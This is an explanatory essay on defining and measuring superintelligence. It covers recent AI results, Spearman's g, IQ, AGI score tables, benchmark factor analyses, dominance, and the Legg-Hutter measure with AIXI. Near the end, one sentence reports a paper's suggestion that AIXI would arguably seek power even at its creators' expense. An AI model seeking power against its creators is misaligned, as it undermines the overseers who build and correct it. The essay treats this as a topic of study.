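AI looks strongest in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus and for how long. The conjecture dates from 1991, and human mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension, and the proof-checking language Lean verified the proof a day later. The models therefore did better than any individual mathematician and better than the community of specialists, who had had 35 years to prove it. Earlier that year, in May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, a subject mathematicians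 had studied for nearly 80 years. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes mixed feelings about a batch of AI results that included a topic on which Yuen had spent a couple of years in graduate school.

AI may not have passed Genewein and colleagues' threshold, even in mathematics. Tens of thousands of experts never spent ten years on local smoothing, and they might have proved it if they had. The comparison is also unfair to them, because they would have to start from the mathematics of 2010, whereas a current model can learn from everything published since. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, raises a similar point about OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's agents reached their solution in 88 hours, but they had earlier human research to build on. Their time does meet the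 speed requirement, since it is about a thousandth of ten years.

An ASI also has to outperform the group reliably, which a few famous successes can't establish. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a better test of reliability, in which OpenAI posed about 4,000 major open problems to a model and published results on 372 of them, about 9%, at an average of roughly three hours of computing each. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Since people had not solved these problems, each full solution goes beyond what humans had managed. The other 91% are of little use for comparing the model with humans, because neither has solved them.

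The results are quite different for ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether the work is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index first came out, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic announced an upgraded version with improvements in coding, reasoning and vision (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*), so the best rate may well be higher by now.

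The baseline here is a single professional chosen for the job. A second professional wouldn't always match the first, so the human level on this index is probably somewhat below 100%, but Fable 5 still fell short on most projects. It would probably beat a typical adult on most of them, since most adults can't design a building or animate a film, although the index doesn't test this. No score on the index could show that a system was an ASI, because even 100% would only mean that it matched one professional at a time. A low score can show that a system isn't an ASI, because a system that can't match one person on most projects won't outperform tens of thousands of people.

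Humans and AI are most closely matched in forecasting. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap between the two was closing on the institute's own benchmark. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, then compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The p-value was 0.935, which means that if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 94% of the time. The result is therefore a statistical tie, which doesn't prove that the teams are equally good.

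The best individual humans were still ahead. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and the best bot beat the other six. Bots did better in the Summer Metaculus Cup, which was open to anyone. In late August, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). A team of all 274 bots in Wilson's comparison lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question, so adding members can make a group much worse. This is presumably why Genewein and colleagues specify a group of the best size rather than the largest.

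Forecasting is also a problem for any definition that requires a superintelligence to beat humans by a large margin in virtually all domains. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss more than half the time, and some world events may be nearly as unpredictable. If the best human teams are already close to the limit of what anyone could foresee, even a superintelligence would beat them only slightly. The definition would then have to exclude such domains or allow a superintelligence to be only slightly better than humans in some of them.

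## Whether intelligence is a single quantity

If we call one system more intelligent than another, rather than better at forecasting or mathematics, we seem to need a scale that measures both systems. The best evidence for such a scale is that people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on the others too.

### Spearman's general factor

The English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), tested how finely children could discriminate with three of their senses, and compared the results with three people's gradings of the children's intelligence. All nine correlations were positive. The smallest was 0.25 and the average was 0.38. The formula for each was

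r = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

where x is how far a child stands above or below the middle of the group on one measure, and y is the same for the other measure. If children who are above the middle on one measure are usually above it on the other, most of the products xy are positive, and so is r.

Later researchers found positive correlations between almost all mental tests, a pattern known as the positive manifold. In one early set of six school measures, the correlations ranged from 0.40 (between musical talent and telling pitches apart) to 0.83 (between classics and French).

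Because the correlations are all positive, a single number per person can summarise many of the differences. The weighted sum of test scores that varies most from person to person, called the first principal component, is roughly what psychologists mean by the general factor, or g. If K tests all correlate with each other at r, this component accounts for (1 + (K − 1)r) / K of the total variance. With six tests and an r of 0.5, that is 3.5 / 6, or 58%. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in real intelligence tests.

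Every x and y in the formula is a distance from the middle of the group, so g describes differences between people rather than an amount of something that each person has. If all 500 pupils in a school had exactly the same abilities, every x and y would be zero and there would be no g to extract, even though the pupils could think as well as anyone.

Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, looked for g within individuals by giving 101 young adults nine memory and speed tasks on about 100 days each. If one general ability rose and fell from day to day, a person's good days at one task would also be good days at the others. After removing the gradual effect of practice, they found much less of this than the differences between people would suggest. On a measure of how evenly the nine tasks contributed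 to the first component, with a maximum of 3, the result was 2.93 between people and 1.06 within them. For almost all the tasks, using the correlations between people to predict someone's good and bad days worked no better than assuming that the person always performed at their own average.

A general factor also doesn't explain why the scores correlate. Spearman pointed out that two people's wealth might rise and fall together because both own shares in the same stock, and left the nature of the common element in mental tests for later research. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without a general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 independent elements and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests share about 25 elements, so they correlate at about 0.5, and six such tests have a first component that accounts for 58% of the variance,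 as in the example above.

Thomson's account predicts that brain damage should impair thinking in general, but some injuries have very specific effects, as *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes. The paper also concludes that a century of research has produced no consensus on where g comes from. Without knowing what links human abilities, we can't assume that it will also link the abilities of machines.

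### Why IQ doesn't extend upwards

An IQ score is a rank converted into a number. Test developers give a test to a large sample of people, rank the results, and assign scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who does better than 97.7% of the sample gets 130, regardless of how many questions they answered correctly.

IQ measures only how a person ranks against other people. An IQ of 200 is (200 − 100) / 15 = 6.67 standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, only about one person in 76 billion scores that high. Roughly eight billion people are alive, so the highest-ranked person would score about 195. An IQ of 300 would belong to one person in about 10⁴⁰. Scores of 200 and 300 therefore don't describe anyone's rank.

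Real tests have no one left to compare with at much lower scores. A sample of 2,000 will contain about three people with IQs above 145 and probably nobody above 160. A machine that answered every question correctly would have done better than everyone in the sample, but we couldn't tell by how much.

It also makes no sense to say that someone with an IQ of 200 is twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100. Test makers could just as well have chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, which would make the two scores about 1,167 and 500. In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagines an AI with an IQ of 6,455 and remarks that we would have no idea what it could do.

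Some relative scales extend beyond the human level. Chess ratings depend on the results of games, and programs can play each other, so a program's rating can keep rising long after it has stopped losing to people. This works because chess has an agreed way to decide who won, but most of what we call intelligence has no agreed way to decide who did better.

### A score for ten abilities

Another approach is to measure several abilities separately and add up the scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of factor analyses of human tests. The theory places g at the top, several broad abilities below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom.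 The paper scores ten broad abilities out of 10 points each, so a total of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
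| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

This definition is easy to apply, since anyone can give a system the tasks and grade the answers. But it is less exact than the percentages suggest, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions and accept that different graders may reach different totals.

The total also depends on how we combine the abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues weight them equally to reward breadth, but say that other weights could be reasonable. They recommend reporting the whole profile, because a system could score 90% overall with a zero for storing memories, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with different kinds of average. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the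 tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Under this mean, GPT-5's score falls from 57% to 0%.

Whatever weights it uses, the scale can't distinguish superintelligence from human-level intelligence, because a system that just matched a well-educated adult in every ability and one that vastly exceeded every human would both score 100%. GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics, so the OpenAI models that proved the local smoothing conjecture a year later could score no higher on that ability.

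Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately set their standard at one educated person, not the combined knowledge and skills of all educated people, and they use Bostrom's 2014 definition for superintelligence. We could extend the scale by adding harder tasks, but then we'd have to decide how many points a new theorem is worth compared with, say, a better memory for films. We couldn't use human test results to decide this, because no human can do the harder tasks.

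Under the definition in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a system must reach the human level across its whole profile of abilities to count as an AGI. A jagged system that falls short in some abilities therefore fails, however strong its best ones are.

### General factors in AI systems

Researchers have also looked for a general factor among AI models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 of them had scores on all five of the main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Among these, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance, far more than in people.

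*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used a newer and larger set of scores, from July 2026, covering 421 configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that require tools. Among the 96 configurations with all 12 scores, the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. No second factor was stronger than random data would produce. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, for which the formula for g gives almost the same share, (1 + 11 × 0.79) / 12 = 81%.

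Other analyses agree fairly well. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ilić and Gignac found a general factor in 2024 that accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

Part of this is that newer models are better at everything. Phone screens, cameras and batteries have also improved together, so their quality correlates strongly across twenty years of phones, but nobody concludes that phones have a general ability. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from each benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. The correlations all stayed positive, so models that were good for their date on one benchmark still tended to be good for their date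 on the others. Zhu made a similar correction, and the main factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of that drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval that runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33.

The general factor may also be weaker in more recent systems. Krakauer found that it accounted for 92% of the variance in scores on four benchmarks among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The second group contained four models, which Krakauer admits is too few to confirm a change.

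*Messier* (2026) reports much lower figures for benchmarks on which models act as agents, such as programming and office work. The first component accounted for 25–33.5% of the variance across individual benchmarks, and 54.8% across five broad groups of them. The figures for individual benchmarks are probably too low, because the analysis gave models an average rank where they had no result, which tends to pull correlations towards zero.

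A strong common factor is useful for prediction. Zhu hid each of the four work benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from a model's average on the other eleven. The average explained 77% of the variance, and using three factors instead raised the figure only to 81%. Someone choosing between language models could learn a lot from a single index.

But a common factor doesn't show how models compare with humans. Before the analysis, researchers rescale each benchmark so that the average model scores zero. If every model gained 30 points in mathematics and lost 30 in planning, the correlations and the factor would stay the same, even if all the models were now far above the human level in mathematics and far below it in planning. Models can therefore share a strong general factor and all be jagged in the same way.

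It also wouldn't show that the models contain a single quantity that we could increase. Differences between models may not match the effects of changing one model, just as the differences between people in Schmiedek and colleagues' study didn't match the changes within them. For example, more training on mathematics might not improve a model's planning at all. The data also come almost entirely from language models built in similar ways. They leave out systems such as the chess engine Stockfish, which would come first on a chess benchmark and last on everything else.

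### The case against a single scale

James Fodor, a critic of Bostrom's 2014 book, argues that it uses three different conceptions of intelligence:

1. the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can perform;
2. a measurable quantity along a single dimension;
3. skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals.

Fodor objects that the book's main argument works only by switching between different conceptions of intelligence. Bostrom uses the first conception when he argues that a superintelligence would be better than us at designing AI, because designing AI is one of the tasks humans perform. He needs the second when he argues that the system would improve itself faster and faster, which he models with an equation for the growth of intelligence. If intelligence is a collection of separate skills, there may be no single variable for the equation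 to describe. Bostrom also argues that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, even maximising the number of paperclips. Fodor thinks this is plausible only under the third conception, because a system that could do everything humans do would also be able to reflect on its goals and might reject such a strange one.

One reader replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once, and that a few features of the mind might account for most of our ability to reason. Fodor answered that rapid growth is less certain if intelligence consists of several quantities, and that Bostrom needs to give evidence that a few such features exist.

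Fodor seems right that the growth equation needs a single variable. But that variable could be skill at designing AI, which is all that Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires. We would then need a separate reason to think that a system's other abilities would improve along with that skill. The objection is also weaker against Bostrom's definition than against the argument built on it, because the phrase "virtually all domains of interest" fits the first conception and doesn't refer to intelligence as a single quantity.

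Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in 2017 that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. He said that intelligence has many dimensions and that different minds are strong on different ones. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no human could do, and a pocket calculator is far better than humans at arithmetic. He added that engineers can't maximise every dimension at once, so we should expect many specialised minds rather than one that is best at everything.

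The first part of this argument shows only that some minds are hard to compare. The second part concerns trade-offs, which apply when resources are fixed. A modern phone is a better camera, map and calculator than the ones most people owned in 1990, even though its makers had to compromise on all three. A system with far more computing power than a human brain might likewise surpass humans on every dimension without being the best possible system on any.

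The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that not even humans have general intelligence. In December 2025 he said that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is "simply an illusion", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that brains are roughly Turing machines and could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He found it remarkable that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

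LeCun and Hassabis were mostly talking about different things. LeCun meant what people do well in practice, and Hassabis meant what they could learn if there were no practical limits. Neither view provides a scale for measuring intelligence. If being general means being roughly a Turing machine, then a home computer from 1980 is general too. And if humans are specialised, a machine could still surpass us at everything we specialise in.

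*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which sets out LeCun's position, proposes judging systems by how quickly and efficiently they learn important new tasks. This replaces a list of skills with a rate of learning, but that rate may also vary from task to task. If one system learns languages faster and another learns games faster, we still have to decide which matters more before we can rank them.

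### Better in every domain

We don't need a single scale to say that one system is more intelligent than another if it is better in every domain. Mathematicians call this dominance. System A dominates system B if

aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every domain i, and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two systems' scores in domain i. For example, GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' table and the same on the other three. GPT-5 therefore can't come out behind, however we weight the abilities. The units don't matter either, because all we need to know in each domain is which system is better. This answers Kelly, since many dimensions are no obstacle to surpassing humans on all of them.

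However, dominance leaves jagged systems unranked. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Mathematics | Planning | Social skills | Compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60 | 60 | 60 | – |
| System A | 95 | 40 | 70 | Unranked |
| System B | 70 | 65 | 75 | Above |
| System C | 90 | 80 | 85 | Above |

C dominates B, and both dominate humans. A can't be ranked against any of them, even C, which is far better than A at planning and only slightly worse at mathematics. We could rank A by averaging, but then we'd be choosing weights again.

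Dominance becomes rarer as we add domains. If two systems' scores were independent and never tied, the chance that one would dominate the other would be 1 in 4 with three domains and 1 in 512 with ten. Positive correlations between domains make dominance much more likely, which is one reason the general factor among AI models matters. If models that are better in one domain are usually better in the others, more pairs of them will have a definite order.

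Dominance permits ties, so it can also apply to domains such as noughts and crosses, which people can already play perfectly. To capture "well beyond the human level", we could require a minimum lead in each domain where a lead is possible, although someone would have to choose the margin for each one.

If a system counts as more intelligent when it beats another in most domains, rather than in every domain, we can lose the ordering. Suppose three systems score (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3) in three domains. The first beats the third in two domains out of three, the third beats the second, and the second beats the first. Bostrom's "virtually all" makes such cycles harder to form, and they don't arise when we compare each system only with humans. They could still prevent us from saying which of several superintelligences was the most intelligent.

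Whether one system dominates another depends on which domains are on the list. Adding a domain can turn a system that dominates humans into one that can't be ranked against them. For example, humans don't dominate squirrels if the list includes remembering where thousands of acorns are.

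## The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that doesn't require choosing a list of domains. It includes every task that a computer could set and uses a formula to weight each one. They developed it at IDSIA, an AI research institute near Lugano in Switzerland.

### One sentence from seventy definitions

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. For example, the psychologist W. F. Dearborn called intelligence "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", and David Wechsler, who designed some of the most widely used IQ tests, included in his definition the ability to deal effectively with one's environment.

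Legg and Hutter found that many of the definitions had the same features. In these definitions, intelligence belongs to an individual who interacts with an environment, helps that individual succeed at some goal, and involves adapting to different goals and environments. They combined these features into a one-sentence definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

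Other definitions list abilities, such as reasoning, planning and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter see these as means of achieving goals. An agent that couldn't plan would fail in many environments, so their definition accounts for planning without mentioning it. It also leaves room for useful abilities that humans don't have. However, they chose the ten definitions they analyse most closely because those definitions express a similar view, which weakens the argument from consensus.

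### From the sentence to a formula

The formula starts with an agent π and an environment μ, which take turns. In each cycle, the agent gets a reward between 0 and 1. The agent can be any rule that gives a probability for each possible action, based on everything that has happened so far. It could be a computer program or a person pressing buttons.

The agent learns its goal from the reward. It always tries to get as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what it has to do to get it. Legg and Hutter could have built a goal into each agent, but then each agent would have only one goal. They could have assumed that someone explains the goal in words, but that would exclude dogs and cats.

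We then need to decide how to compare rewards that arrive at different times. Suppose a quick agent soon finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while an explorer earns an average of 0.2 for 80 cycles and 1.0 in every cycle after that. After 100 cycles the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. The usual solution is to discount later rewards, for example by 5% per cycle. At that rate an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. Whatever rate we choose, some tasks need longer plans than that rate encourages.

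Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a rate by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. An agent's result in an environment is then

V(π, μ) = the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … ≤ 1

where r₁ is the reward in the first cycle, and so on. The game of guessing coin tosses pays up to $1 a round for ever, so it doesn't qualify. It would qualify if the prize were 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on, because these prizes add up to 1. Another environment could pay nothing for a thousand rounds and then pay 1 all at once. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, points out that the full set of environments includes every possible preference between earlier and later rewards, so the measure doesn't need a discount rate.

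The range of environments should be as wide as possible, but Legg and Hutter include only computable ones, meaning those whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. Most of the others have no finite description, so nobody could run them as a test, and they have little structure for an agent to learn. Computable environments can still be random. For example, a very short program can give the probability that a fair coin lands heads, even though no program can predict the toss. The set also includes environments that change over time or contain other agents, if a program could simulate them.

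There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. If each had a weight of one in a million, the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, in line with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on this principle too. If test-takers have to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and its next value is 58. We prefer 10 because "add two" is a much simpler rule.

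Weighting by simplicity also stops the measure from rewarding luck. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds any sensible player says yes every time, but in the 13th round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice, and a player who does so scores higher overall, because the game without the gun has a shorter program and therefore more weight.

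The weight of an environment is 2^−K(μ), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight. A complex environment can still be easy, for example if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight by complexity because Occam's razor concerns which environment the agent is probably in, not how hard it is to do well there.

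An agent's score is the sum of its results, each multiplied by the weight of the environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ), over all computable environments μ with a total reward of at most 1

The sum is finite because Legg and Hutter use a type of reference machine on which no valid program is the beginning of another. If 01 is a program, for example, then 010 and 0111 are not. If every string of bits counted as a program, there would be two programs of one bit, four of two bits, and so on. The programs of each length would have a combined weight of 1, and the total would be infinite. To see why the restriction prevents this, suppose we write down bits by tossing a coin until they form a program. The chance of getting a particular program of K bits is 2^−K, and we can't get two programs from the same tosses, so the chances add up to at most 1, and so do the weights. Since no result exceeds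 1 either, every score lies between 0 and 1.

### An example with three environments

Suppose there were only three environments, A, B and C, with complexities of 2, 4 and 6 bits. A generalist earns 0.6 in each. A specialist earns the maximum of 1.0 in B but only 0.1 in the others.

| Environment | Weight | Generalist's reward | Weighted | Specialist's reward | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
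| A (2 bits) | 0.2500 | 0.6 | 0.1500 | 0.1 | 0.0250 |
| B (4 bits) | 0.0625 | 0.6 | 0.0375 | 1.0 | 0.0625 |
| C (6 bits) | 0.0156 | 0.6 | 0.0094 | 0.1 | 0.0016 |
| **Score** | | | **0.197** | | **0.089** |

The generalist's score is more than twice the specialist's. With equal weights it would still win, but only by 0.6 to 0.4.

However, a broader agent doesn't always score higher. A specialist in A that earned 0.1 elsewhere would score 0.258, more than the generalist, while a specialist in C would score only 0.047. Legg describes a similar case involving the chess computer Deep Blue. A program that could only learn to predict the sequences 0000… and 1111… would outscore it, because those sequences are so much simpler than chess. Legg admits this is counter-intuitive.

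The measure does better with general agents. Legg and Hutter consider a series of simple ones, each more capable than the last:

- An agent that acts at random scores low, though not zero, because some environments pay out whatever it does.
- A basic learner records which action has paid best after each observation and usually repeats it. It does better than the random agent in almost every environment, and better overall than Deep Blue.
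- A learner that also remembers the previous cycle can succeed where the reward comes from alternating between two actions, which the basic learner can't do.
- A learner that plans two steps ahead can also give up a small reward now for a larger one later.

Legg and Hutter illustrate planning with a playground slide. In cycle k, resting at the bottom earns 2^−(k+4), climbing earns nothing and sliding down earns 2^−k. An agent that always rests collects 1/16 in total, while one that alternates between climbing and sliding collects 1/3. An agent that looks only at the next reward will usually rest.

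In these cases, the more flexible agent scores higher, as we would expect. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that with more complex agents, it is usually hard to work out which one scores higher.

### AIXI

Hutter had already defined an agent, AIXI, that has the highest possible score. It extends a theory of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Solomonoff's predictor considers every computable explanation of a sequence but can't influence what comes next. AIXI chooses actions after considering every computable environment it might be in.

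AIXI begins by giving each hypothesis ν about its environment a weight of 2^−K(ν). As it gains experience, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

w(ν) ∝ 2^−K(ν) × (the probability of the observations and rewards so far, if ν is true)

For example, suppose AIXI is playing the coin game and the only two hypotheses are that the coins are fair and that each lands heads 80% of the time. Suppose also that the program for fair coins is two bits shorter, so that hypothesis starts with four times the weight. Two heads come up with probability 0.25 if the coins are fair and 0.64 if they are biased. After one round with two heads, the ratio of the fair weight to the biased weight falls from 4 : 1 to 1 : 0.64, and the best guess is still one head. After another such round it is 0.25 : 0.41, so AIXI now gives more weight to biased coins and guesses two heads.

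AIXI chooses the plan with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the hypotheses according to their current weights, rather than acting only on the most likely hypothesis. A plan specifies what to do after every possible series of observations. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) expresses this as one formula that alternates between choosing the best action and averaging over what might happen next, until the end of the agent's life.

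The same calculation determines how much AIXI explores, so it needs no separate bonus for novelty. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI will try something unfamiliar if what it would learn is likely to increase its later rewards. It stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment.

No agent has a higher expected total reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with weights of 2^−K. The Legg-Hutter score measures this weighted average, once we define AIXI without discounting and limit it to environments with bounded rewards. AIXI therefore has the highest score by construction, so its score is no evidence that the scale measures intelligence. Legg and Hutter derived the score from an earlier ranking that Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations.

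AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent has to choose between two unmarked doors, one leading to plentiful reward forever and the other to none. An agent built to choose the left door does perfectly if that door is the good one, but AIXI can only guess, because no agent can succeed both in that environment and in its mirror image without being told which one it is in.

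Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This result is fairly weak, because many agents may be Pareto optimal, and it doesn't show that any of them does well. He proved a more informative result too, which is that if any agent can learn to behave optimally throughout some class of environments, so can a version of AIXI restricted to that class.

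But learning can take a very long time. If only one of about a million buttons gives a reward, it takes about 20 bits to specify the right one, but AIXI would need about half a million attempts on average to find it, as would any other agent without inside information. Prediction is much easier. If a 20-bit program describes how a sequence of 0s and 1s arises, the squared errors in Solomonoff's predictions add up to less than 7, however long the sequence.

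Researchers also conjectured that AIXI would eventually behave optimally in any computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that this is false, because with some initial weights it never does. Adding exploration can help. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces a different agent, AIQI, which predicts how much reward its actions will bring instead of modelling the whole environment. The paper proves that AIQI eventually behaves within a small margin of optimal if it initially gives some weight to the truth. But AIQI can't have a higher Legg-Hutter score than AIXI. The score measures average reward over an agent's lifetime, and an agent that explores more may lose reward early on.

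AIXI is incomputable, so nobody can build it, and engineers can only approximate it.

### Machines and animals

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter say they wanted a measure that would work for a person, a monkey or a new learning algorithm. IQ tests don't do this, partly because an IQ is only a rank. If machines were ranked this way, their scores would change whenever someone built a better one, whereas a Legg-Hutter score doesn't depend on how others perform.

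The measure also doesn't depend on which abilities a particular culture or species values. Legg and Hutter base their weights on computation because every general model of computation proposed so far can compute the same things. They acknowledge that the weights still depend to some extent on the reference machine.

Using rewards makes the measure suitable for animals, since psychologists already test animals by rewarding them with food. The measure also tests learning directly. Most IQ tests set one-off problems, so a quick learner with little education may do badly. Legg and Hutter argue that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until someone reprogrammed it.

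Finally, the score depends only on what an agent does. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent-seeming conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Many people intuitively feel that such a machine has no intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that if a machine succeeds across a huge range of environments, they don't care how it does so. They take the same view of consciousness and understanding, which matter to the score only if they affect performance. This seems reasonable for a definition of superintelligence, because people mostly want to know what such a system could do.

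It is less clear that the measure would be fair to animals in practice. Legg and Hutter mention that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses. A rat's score would therefore depend on whether the observations reached it as smells or as lights. The formula specifies what information an environment sends but not how to present it to a particular animal. Legg and Hutter also point out that using rewards risks confusing failure to solve a task with failure to work out what the task is.

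### Superintelligence as a high score

On this account, a superintelligence is an agent that scores well above humans, but nobody knows what humans would score. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in very simple environments but are unsure about more complex ones, because much of the brain specialises in processing what our senses detect. They suggest that humans may not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

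We also don't know how far the human score is below the maximum. If A, B and C were the only environments, a perfect agent would score 0.328, so no system could score much higher than a human who scored 0.3, however capable it was. Something similar may be true of the real score, because complex environments count for so little. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that performance in environments of at most 100 bits almost completely determines the score. Two agents with similar scores could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

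A high score also wouldn't show that an agent's goals were good for people. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the score to support their definitions of AGI and ASI, with AIXI at the end of the continuum. But they say that their use of the score is "not literal", and they don't calculate it for any system. They use it mainly to explain what it would mean for a system to become more and more generally intelligent.

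Their caveats show why the score would be hard to use more literally. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, so a fair comparison would have to give AIXI, which starts with no experience, the same text first. Even then, a specialised system might beat AIXI on a particular benchmark, although AIXI would eventually win as the range of tasks grew. The score also rises smoothly as ideal algorithms get more computing power, but the abilities of real systems may improve unevenly.

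Genewein and colleagues also consider whether "all computable tasks" is too broad for comparisons with humans. We could include only tasks that interest humans now or will in the future, but many of the proofs about AIXI would then no longer apply. A milder change would be to give less weight to tasks that don't interest humans. Either way, someone would have to decide which tasks interest humans, which is also a problem with Bostrom's "domains of interest".

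The measure does help with Wang's question of whether any level of intelligence exists above the human one. AIXI has the highest possible intelligence on this measure, and no computer program can fully match it. If human thinking is also computable, there is at least some room between human intelligence and AIXI's.

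## Objections to the Legg-Hutter measure

### Incomputability

Nobody can calculate an agent's Legg-Hutter score, because the weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute for every environment. The rewards are hard to measure too. An environment might give no reward for a billion cycles and then give all of it at once, so a test of any fixed length could end before the reward arrives.

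Legg and Hutter reply that a definition differs from a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so people run many statistical tests. If we defined a random sequence as one that passes those tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter prefer to keep the ideal definition and improve the tests. This is a good defence of the score as a definition, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular system is superintelligent.

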